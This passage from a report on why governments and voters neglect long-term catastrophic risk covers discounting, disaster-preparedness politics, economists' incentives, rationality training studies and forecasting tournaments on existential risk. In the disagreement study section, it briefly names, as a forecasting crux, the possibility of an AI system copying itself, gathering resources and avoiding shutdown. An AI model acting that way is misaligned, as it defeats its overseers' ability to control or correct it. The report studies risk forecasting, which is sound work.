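Voters may also reject long-term programmes because the benefits come late. Suppose a programme costs a taxpayer $100 now and is due to pay her $200 in 15 years. If she discounts later benefits by 5% a year, the payment is worth about $96 to her now and she will vote against the programme. But a perfectly patient taxpayer might also vote against it. If he thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a new government will cancel the programme, it has only a 46% chance of lasting 15 years, so the payment is worth about $93 to him.

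Their votes look the same, but the remedies differ. The first taxpayer needs to receive the money sooner, and the second needs a guarantee.

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews designed an experiment to separate impatience from uncertainty as reasons for favouring the short term. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they report that people gave less weight to policy benefits that would arrive later, largely because they were uncertain whether a policy would have its intended effects and whether politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience itself was responsible.

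Jacobs and Matthews developed the idea in a later article, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017). A voter who pays for a public investment has to worry that officials will spend the money on something else, and that a future government will have good reasons to break the promise. Support should therefore depend on who controls the money and what rules bind them. They conclude that much American opposition to taxes comes from distrust of particular institutions rather than a general dislike of government action.

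Distrust doesn't explain everything. Gilens and colleagues found that people didn't consider the risk of corruption a strong reason to prefer relief to prevention. But someone who doubts a promise about her own pension has far more reason to doubt one about the year 2500. No government can guarantee much about benefits that distant, so such doubt may be reasonable.

### When governments have invested

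In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs studied pension policy in four countries and identified three conditions for long-term investment. Politicians must be safe enough from being voted out to impose a cost now, believe that the investment will pay off, and stop organised groups from shifting the cost onto someone else.

Canada overcame these obstacles in the late 1990s. Its public pension plan was heading for a shortfall, and the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% by 2003. They put the extra money into a fund with an independent investment board. Because governments from several parties shared responsibility for the increase, voters had no obvious party to punish, and the separate fund made it harder for later politicians to spend the money elsewhere. But the reform protected people who were already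 working and could expect a pension, so it is much better evidence that democracies can plan a few decades ahead than that they can plan a thousand years ahead.

Disasters can also create an opportunity to prepare for future ones. Experts warned in January 2005 that poor levees exposed California's Central Valley to catastrophic flooding. The state acted only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 1E, which provided $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work.

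Public concern about preventing a disaster may fade within a few years of the last one. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents said repairing the levees and other flood defences should be one of the city's top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern, although the questions were different, so the real decline was probably smaller. Hurricane Betsy had prompted a federal project in 1965 to strengthen the city's defences. Officials planned to finish it in 1978, then in 1991 and then in 2008, and it was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

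### Pandemic preparedness after Covid-19

Covid-19 was a much larger test of whether a disaster makes people prepare for the next one. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion to respond to the pandemic and its economic effects. The Biden administration asked for less than 2% of that sum, spread over five years, to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never approved the request.

Spending on preparedness did rise somewhat. The federal government's main programmes for developing and stockpiling medical countermeasures, including its pandemic flu programme, received about $2.3 billion for 2020, in a budget passed just before the pandemic. They received about $3.1 billion for 2023 and a similar amount for 2024. Inflation accounts for around half of the increase. The administration had wanted an average of $17.6 billion a year in new money.

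Public support fell much less than this would suggest. Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey with 2,104 people in late 2023. On a 100-point scale, support for spending more on disaster prevention was 6.6 points lower than in 2021, and support for spending more on relief was 3 points lower. People still wanted to prioritise prevention, for public health disasters as well as natural ones. Congress had turned down the large request in 2022, when Covid-19 was still killing many Americans, so fading memories are a poor explanation for that decision.

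The next reversal was a deliberate choice rather than a result of forgetting about pandemics. In 2025, the Trump administration tried to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants from health departments and other bodies, although courts blocked part of the cut. It also began to wind down 22 projects developing mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Officials argued that the emergency was over and that mRNA vaccines were a poor investment, a view many scientists reject. Other governments kept working on the problem, and in May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement.

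The American figures only loosely fit the common description of pandemic policy as a cycle of panic and neglect. Routine spending ended up higher than before, and some of the later cuts were deliberate. Preparedness has to survive changes of government as well as the public's loss of interest.

### What economists are rewarded for

Officials depend on researchers to tell them which precautions are worth buying, and researchers have careers to protect too. In *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Noy and Noy (2022) argue that the methods required in academic economics rule out most potential research on the far future. They do think economists have done well on the abstract theory of the far future.

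An economist's chances of a permanent job depend heavily on publishing in five leading journals. According to Noy and Noy, these journals favour mathematical theory, clean estimates of cause and effect, or models that combine the two. To measure how class size affects later earnings, for example, an economist can compare similar pupils who happened to be in classes of different sizes. Nobody can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, so someone studying one has to combine history, expert forecasts, interviews and ideas from other subjects. The profession gives little credit for such work.

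Noy and Noy call this preference "hardness", a term they borrow from the economist George Akerlof. They credit it with making economists careful about claiming that one thing causes another, but complain that it also leads economists to neglect important questions they can't answer precisely.

They give an example from climate economics. William Nordhaus's influential model calculates the damage from warming as

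D = 0.00236 × ΔT²

Here D is the share of the world's output lost and ΔT is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius. The formula implies that three degrees of warming costs about 2% of output and six degrees only 8.5%. It is easy to work with, but it leaves out uncertainty about the damage and the small chance of disaster. Noy and Noy blame hardness for these omissions. They acknowledge an important exception, a 2009 paper in which Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic risks can make standard cost-benefit analysis break down.

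Noy and Noy think most economists haven't heard of longtermism, and that governments and international organisations rarely ask for research on it. They doubt that more publicity or funding would be enough, because most economists would rather have a paper in a top journal than a large grant.

Many economists dislike their field's current research norms. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) surveyed about 8,000 economists worldwide. Most wanted research to be more relevant to policy, draw more on other disciplines and take more risks, and influential editors and reviewers largely agreed. But a second survey of about 1,100 economists found that they greatly underestimated how many colleagues shared these views. Like the legislators who misjudge their voters, economists may be avoiding work that others would welcome. Neither survey covered the far future, though, so economists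 who want more useful research may still prefer to study near-term problems such as next year's unemployment.

Noy and Noy wrote their chapter in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the boom in AI research that followed was a test of their argument. In September 2025, Shakked Noy wrote in Tremlett's thread that the argument had held up well. He said economists were publishing far more about AI, but mostly short-term studies or theories based on past automation. He acknowledged some useful longer-term work and an upcoming conference on transformative AI at the National Bureau of Economic Research, but saw no sign that such work was reaching the top journals. He was judging his own prediction and gave no count of papers, and three years is a short test in a field where papers often take years to appear.

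The growing economic literature on existential risk is some evidence against the argument. Charles Jones, whose estimates of how much to spend on AI safety appeared earlier in this report, published a theoretical paper on AI and existential risk in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a prestigious journal but not one of the five. But Noy and Noy expected theory to do better than other long-term research, because it suits economists' existing methods. Jones's models can show how the right level of spending depends on the size of the risk and how much of that risk spending can remove. To estimate those two numbers, economists would need the kind of evidence that their leading journals are least likely to publish.

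## Training individuals to reason better

If people neglect the long-run future partly because they misjudge large numbers, small probabilities and unfamiliar dangers, teaching them to reason better might help. That proposal depends on four claims.

1. Training leads people to make fewer errors.
2. The improvement lasts and carries over to real decisions.
3. People who reason better give more weight to existential risk.
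4. Those people then do something effective about it.

Psychologists have tested the first claim many times and the second occasionally, but there is very little evidence on the other two. If each of the four steps works for half the people who reach it, an organisation has to train an average of 16 people to get one who does something useful about existential risk.

### The case for teaching rationality

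In his 2009 essay "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", Yudkowsky argued that some causes are hard to appreciate without thinking a little more carefully than usual, so their supporters should all want more people to think carefully. A campaign against existential risk might win over only a few of the people it taught, but it would also win over some of those taught by other causes. However, the causes face a free-rider problem of their own, because each does best by leaving the teaching to the others.

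Anna Salamon, who had worked on the risks of AI since 2008, described a different failure in "Humans are not automatically strategic" (2010). She argued that people can have a goal without ever asking how they would know if they were getting closer to it, or what has worked for others. She was responding to the example of an aspiring comedian who tries to improve by watching reruns of a cartoon. This failure of instrumental rationality can affect someone who already cares about the long-run future. A person who wants to prevent pandemics might take the first public health job she finds, without asking whether it helps prevent them.

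At Yudkowsky's suggestion, Salamon helped set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began running workshops in 2012. Its instructors taught people, for example, that when they noticed an important problem they should spend five timed minutes trying to solve it, and that they should plan for obstacles before starting a project. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), a fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that about 1,900 people had attended a programme lasting at least four and a half days.

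### What changed after a workshop

Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' answers to a survey shortly before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. A gain of 0.24 would move an average participant to about the 59th percentile of the group's earlier scores.

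| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| Income | +0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The survey also tested four kinds of reasoning error and found no significant improvement. This is only weak evidence that the workshops failed to reduce bias, because the tests had little chance of detecting a change. To avoid asking anyone the same question twice, Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so he was comparing two small, separate groups. On the tests of calibration (whether people are as accurate as they are confident), anchoring and framing, the participants showed no significant bias in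 the first place, so there was no clear error for the workshop to remove.

The remaining test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share of participants who got it right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards. The study had about 60 people in each group, but it would have needed about 450 to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that size.

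The gains elsewhere are also hard to interpret, because there was no control group. CFAR thought it would be too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then make them wait a year. Some participants might have improved anyway, although people who took the second survey later had improved no more than those who took it earlier, and Keys points out that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at their age. If the 61 people who didn't reply had not changed, the true gains would be about 69% as large as the reported ones.

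A bigger problem is that participants were describing themselves, and the workshop had taught them which answers were good. Someone who has learned that it is wise to plan for obstacles may say she does so more often even if she doesn't. The study also did not focus on how accurate participants' beliefs were or how much good the participants did, which matter most for the long-run future.

### Controlled trials

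Academic researchers have tested training in more controlled conditions. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, funded by an American intelligence research agency, that randomly assigned people to watch a half-hour video about three biases or play a computer game for about an hour. In the first experiment, players searched for a missing neighbour, made decisions on limited evidence, and then learned how biased those decisions had been.

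Immediately afterwards, players' bias scores were 46% lower in the first experiment and 32% lower in the second. They were still 35% lower after two months in the first and 24% lower after three months in the second. The videos had smaller effects, about 20% at both follow-ups. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at taking the tests. But practice can't explain why players improved more than viewers, who took the same tests. The players' advantage was clear after two months in the first experiment but could have been due to chance after three months in the second.

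*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first of these games would improve a decision when people didn't know they were being tested for bias. It analysed the decisions of 290 graduate business students in Paris, some of whom played the game before a class exercise and some after it. The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student ran a motor racing team and decided whether to race on a cold day. The prize money favoured racing, but anyone who carefully compared two graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

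In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of untrained students wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had already played the game. The article reports this as a 29% reduction, but its percentages give 19%, the figure in the publisher's online abstract. The training changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 24, and most trained students still chose to race.

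Students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier, and the trained group scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But the training effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and it was larger among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the exercise. It is encouraging that the training carried over to an unannounced exercise, though a classroom case is still quite different from a decision with real money or lives at stake.

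In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway report the longest-lasting effects. They followed 397 students at an American university, 113 of whom took a one-semester course in critical thinking while the rest took other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have already put into it. Once students agreed this was a mistake, they spent the rest of the semester learning to spot it in harder cases.

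In the tests, students read a flawed argument and rated how much reason it gave them to accept its conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong), so lower ratings are better. The next table shows average ratings at the start of the course, at the end, and 16 months after it ended, for the 94 students who answered the follow-up.

| Flaw in the argument | Took the course | Took other courses |
|---|---|---|
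| Treating a correlation as a cause | 4.5 → 2.3 → 3.4 | 4.3 → 4.3 → 5.0 |
| Ignoring that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.8 → 2.0 → 3.2 | 4.8 → 4.9 → 4.3 |
| Counting money or effort that is already lost | 4.8 → 1.5 → 1.9 | 5.6 → 5.4 → 4.2 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 5.5 → 2.4 → 2.3 | 5.3 → 5.5 → 5.0 |
| Expecting luck to even out | 2.0 → 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.2 → 2.4 → 2.5 |

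The course greatly reduced every error except the last, which most students already avoided. The benefit for the first two had partly faded by the follow-up but was still substantial.

These results have weaknesses too. Only 28 of the 94 had taken the course, one of the researchers had taught it, students chose their own classes, and each test had just one question per bias. The follow-up used new arguments in the same format, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how well the skills carry over to other settings.

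There is fairly good evidence that training with plenty of practice and feedback can reduce particular errors for months. But none of these trials taught people to overcome scope neglect or the availability heuristic, which are more likely than those errors to make people neglect the long-run future. Someone who has learned to ignore money already spent may still value saving 200,000 birds no more than saving 2,000.

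### Whether better reasoners care more about the long run

By the present-generation standard, better reasoning can help by teaching people to judge dangers more accurately. Those who want to stay alive will then want more protection if they have been underestimating the risk, and less if they have been overestimating it.

The impartial standard also requires concern for people in the distant future, which a course in logic or statistics may not produce. Careful reasoners can hold a person-affecting view, doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions over thousands of years, or refuse to act on tiny probabilities. Some longtermists might change their minds after studying the objections.

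Direct evidence is scarce and mixed. In surveys by Schubert and colleagues, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But when Coleman and colleagues gave people a short course in expected value, it didn't change the priority they gave to preventing extinction, though a semester-long course might have more effect.

Some of CFAR's former participants went on to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, or to help found the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk. Their careers are limited evidence of the workshops' effect, because many people came because they already belonged to the effective altruism movement and wanted to do more good. Participants were also unusually good reasoners before the workshop, when 34% solved the puzzle about Anne,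 compared with 14% in an earlier psychology study.

CFAR's staff and donors added to this selection. Salamon wrote in 2025 that she had paid most attention to guests who might do good work on AI safety, give money, or help build the community. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to reduce the risk in some other way. Many former participants would probably have worked on AI risk even if the classes had taught them nothing.

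The workshops may also have changed people's priorities through friendship rather than better reasoning. Participants lived with the staff and each other for several days, and some reconsidered their careers. Someone who took up AI safety afterward may have reasoned their way to it or adopted the views of people they liked and admired.

### CFAR's turn towards AI safety

In a December 2016 post, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, CFAR announced that it would concentrate on improving how people working on existential risk think, both individually and together. It argued that poor collective reasoning was holding back AI safety work more than a shortage of supporters. It would focus on AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, members of the effective altruism movement, and people with a serious interest in rationality itself. It would still run its general workshops for the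 time being.

With this strategy, the organisation no longer has to change anyone's priorities, so it avoids relying on the claim with the least evidence. In the earlier illustration, it would have to train eight people instead of 16 to get one who does something useful.

But a fixed cause can distort the teaching. If instructors hope students will decide AI safety is important, they may take agreement as a sign of good reasoning and disagreement as a sign that the student needs more help. One reader who shared CFAR's concern about AI replied that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view instead of thinking the question through. The reader suggested leaving CFAR as it was and setting up a separate organisation for AI safety. Another reader had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR seemed independent of MIRI.

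Salamon's later account partly supports the objection. She wrote that she had been constantly frightened about AI, and too tired to take much interest in guests whose skills were unrelated to it. She said this had made the alumni community narrower. She also said that she and her colleagues had presented themselves as greater authorities on how to think than she now believes they were.

CFAR stopped running regular workshops in 2020 and returned in 2025, when it advertised two pilot workshops for about 25 people each, at $2,000 to $5,000 a place (*CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*). It also asked to be called "a" rather than "the" Center for Applied Rationality. Salamon thought the first pilot avoided the old problems. A former employee advised people not to go, claiming that some staff had in the past put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. He gave no details, and said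 that more than 95% of participants had not been affected. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop, for 30 September to 4 October 2026, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*.

In the 2025 announcement, CFAR also asked readers what data it should collect to measure its effect. One useful experiment would admit applicants at random, teach those admitted to reason without mentioning existential risk, and ask all the applicants a year later how they ranked existential risk against other problems. If the people who attended ranked it higher than those who didn't, selection and social pressure to share the instructors' views would be poor explanations.

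### Knowing about biases without becoming less biased

Yudkowsky ended his 2008 chapter on biases by warning that people who have read about biases can find a reason to dismiss almost any uncomfortable idea, because it will resemble some known psychological error. He advised readers to deal with an opponent's factual mistakes before diagnosing the opponent's psychology. For example, estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, and analysing the minds of people who worry about asteroids won't help.

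Both sides of the debate about existential risk can accuse each other of bias instead of addressing the arguments. A longtermist can accuse a sceptic of scope neglect, and the sceptic can reply that people have long predicted the end of the world. Neither accusation helps settle whether an engineered pandemic is likely. Training could even make this worse if people look for errors mainly in arguments they dislike, because each new kind of error they learn about gives them another way to avoid changing their minds.

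The experiments by Morewedge and colleagues suggest that recognising biases and avoiding them are separate skills. Right after the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of identifying biases and those who had played the game scored 59, but the players' own answers were less biased.

Good training doesn't have to make people smug, however. The same game made players less likely to think other people were more biased than they were, and the students in Paris who had played it were less confident in their decisions. The critical thinking course might instead make people too sceptical. Bishop and colleagues found that students who had taken it were slightly more sceptical than others of two reasonable arguments, but they aren't sure whether this was healthy caution or excessive doubt.

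### From better reasoning to better outcomes

Someone who reasons well and worries about existential risk may still be unable to do much about it. A legislator who learns to judge small probabilities correctly still depends on voters who rarely notice prevention, and a small country still gains by letting other countries pay for it. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR published case studies of its impact in January 2017. Individual success stories can show what people did after a workshop, but not whether they would have done it anyway.

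Better reasoning may also help the people who create the risks. A scientist developing a dangerous technology can plan for obstacles and drop projects that aren't working, just as one developing a safeguard can. Suppose 20 people work on a dangerous technology for every one who works on protection against it, and training makes all of them 10% more productive. The training then adds two people's worth of work on the technology and a tenth of a person's worth on the protection.

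Learning to plan better helps people reach whatever goals they already have, while learning to judge evidence better may show them that a project is too dangerous to continue. The *Challenger* exercise taught that second lesson, and an inventor who would die in a catastrophe has some reason to heed it. But some of the clearest gains in CFAR's study were in conscientiousness and in how effectively people said they approached projects, which would be just as useful for building something dangerous. An inventor who judges the risk correctly may also go ahead anyway if most of it falls on other people.

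## Forecasting and pooled judgement about catastrophic risk

A group can judge a danger better than nearly all its members, even if none of them has learned to reason better. Suppose 100 people each estimate a number and are typically wrong by 10 points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 1 point. But if half the variance in their errors has a common source, such as a misleading news story they all read, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and asking thousands more people hardly helps.

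### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. When she gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The Brier score is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between her forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

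Suppose two forecasters predict rain over ten days, three of which turn out wet. The first gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The second gives 60% on five days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.12, where lower is better, because the second is better at telling wet days from dry ones.

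The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Pooling forecasts improves the score too. If one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens, they score 0.01 and 0.36, an average of 0.185. Their average forecast, 65%, scores about 0.12. Unless everyone agrees, the average forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average, though it may do worse than the best of them. Once people have track records, a group can also give more weight to those who have done well.

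Prediction markets pool people's judgements through trading. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Someone with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards her estimate. People who keep making mistakes run out of money.

### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested these ideas in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as foreign elections and protests. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course that taught habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. The course improved accuracy by roughly 10%. People assigned to teams, who could share information and question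 each other's reasons, also did better than people working alone.

After each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If luck explained their success, they would have fallen back towards the average, but as a group they stayed ahead.

Most of the questions resolved within about a year. Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But forecasting extinction by 2100 means looking about 90 times further ahead than 300 days.

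### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people to forecast catastrophes up to 2100. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

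1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed theirs in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants also explained their reasons, and FRI paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. It set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For longer-term questions, it paid people for predicting what the other participants would say.

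The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The next table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a summary of the AI results by Hadshar and FRI. For each particular risk, "experts" means specialists in that field.

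| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar dangers, which have left geological and astronomical records, but disagreed most about AI, which has no such record. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats, which suggests that their answers partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is.

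Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. The experts may therefore have been unusually worried. But Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and that three superforecasters had refused because they thought the risks weren't real.

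The two groups still disagreed widely after four months of argument. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger said that news about AI safety during the tournament might explain some of the change. He also described unproductive exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

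Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on questions that nobody would ever score. In support, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The format may also have contributed. Some participants complained afterwards that they had to argue with anonymous teammates through written comments, and that replies could take more than a week.

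### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on these. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in clean technology. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

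Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, as the theory of pooling predicts. It may also have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

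FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The superforecasters' larger error about AI is only weak evidence against their low estimate of its dangers, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

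### Why the two sides disagree

To test whether more time and better conversations would reduce the disagreement, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Both sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

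The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether an independent group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Karger said the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if the group did find this, but they gave that only about a 1% chance.

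The two groups agreed more closely about the more distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has been fatal to less intelligent ones.

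The two sides disagree about timing and about which part of history is relevant, and neither question will have a clear answer by 2030. But the study was small, and many of the worried participants came through the effective altruism movement or the study's funder, so the results may not apply to experts in general.

### Why extinction is hard to forecast

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament, that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to this subject because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

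Betting markets can't reliably estimate the risk of extinction. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out, so it is worthless even to someone who thinks extinction is likely. People could collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100, but at an interest rate of 5%, a dollar in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents in 2026, so a low price would mostly reflect the long wait for payment.

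Scoring has a similar flaw. If humanity survives, a forecast of a 1% chance of extinction scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 6% scores 0.0036, where lower is better. The lower forecast therefore scores better whether or not the danger was real. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to score the forecasts.

Very small probabilities are also hard to express. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list in another survey, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. FRI hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview in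 2024, so nobody knew how much the wording affected their answers.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is reciprocal scoring, in which people are paid for predicting the forecasts of a well-chosen group, so their scores don't depend on waiting for the event. In an experiment that Karger describes, 500 people received no reward for accuracy, 500 earned money for being close to the truth, and 500 earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

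But the researchers in that experiment could check the answers to their questions. On a question about 2100, the method rewards people for matching the chosen group even if the whole group is wrong. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, and superforecasters made better predictions of this kind than experts did. According to Hadshar, this lead came from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. The lead may therefore reflect familiarity with each other rather than insight.

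Another approach is to test different ways of asking about rare events on events with known rates. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American had less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the figure he gave of about 1 in 50,000. Experiments like this can show which ways of asking produce accurate answers, though a method that works for bee stings may not work for something that has never happened.

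Early indicators could also help if forecasters agree in advance how each result would change their minds. Agreeing in advance makes a surprise harder to explain away, but the 2023 study shows that two sides may expect to learn little from even a good indicator.

### AI systems as forecasters

Superforecasters are rare and their time is expensive. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, argues that such systems could be used very widely if they match the best human forecasters. Most of these systems combine a large language model with a program that guides it through research and reasoning, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

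AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems only on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, found that the best models did worse than superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems did as well as superforecasters on the same test. That September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by a forecasting website.

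In a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but only by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to the pool made it worse. Systems built on the same few language models may also share errors that pooling can't remove.

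These contests reveal little about forecasts for 2100. Their questions resolve within months, and some concern trivia such as chess ratings and podcast rankings. Developers can give an AI system old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and use the results to improve it. But testing a 50-year forecast this way would require a system trained only on data from at least 50 years ago. For now, AI systems can make it much cheaper to track early indicators and update short-term forecasts, but no one knows whether they are better than people at estimating the risk of extinction.

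### Whether better probabilities would reduce neglect

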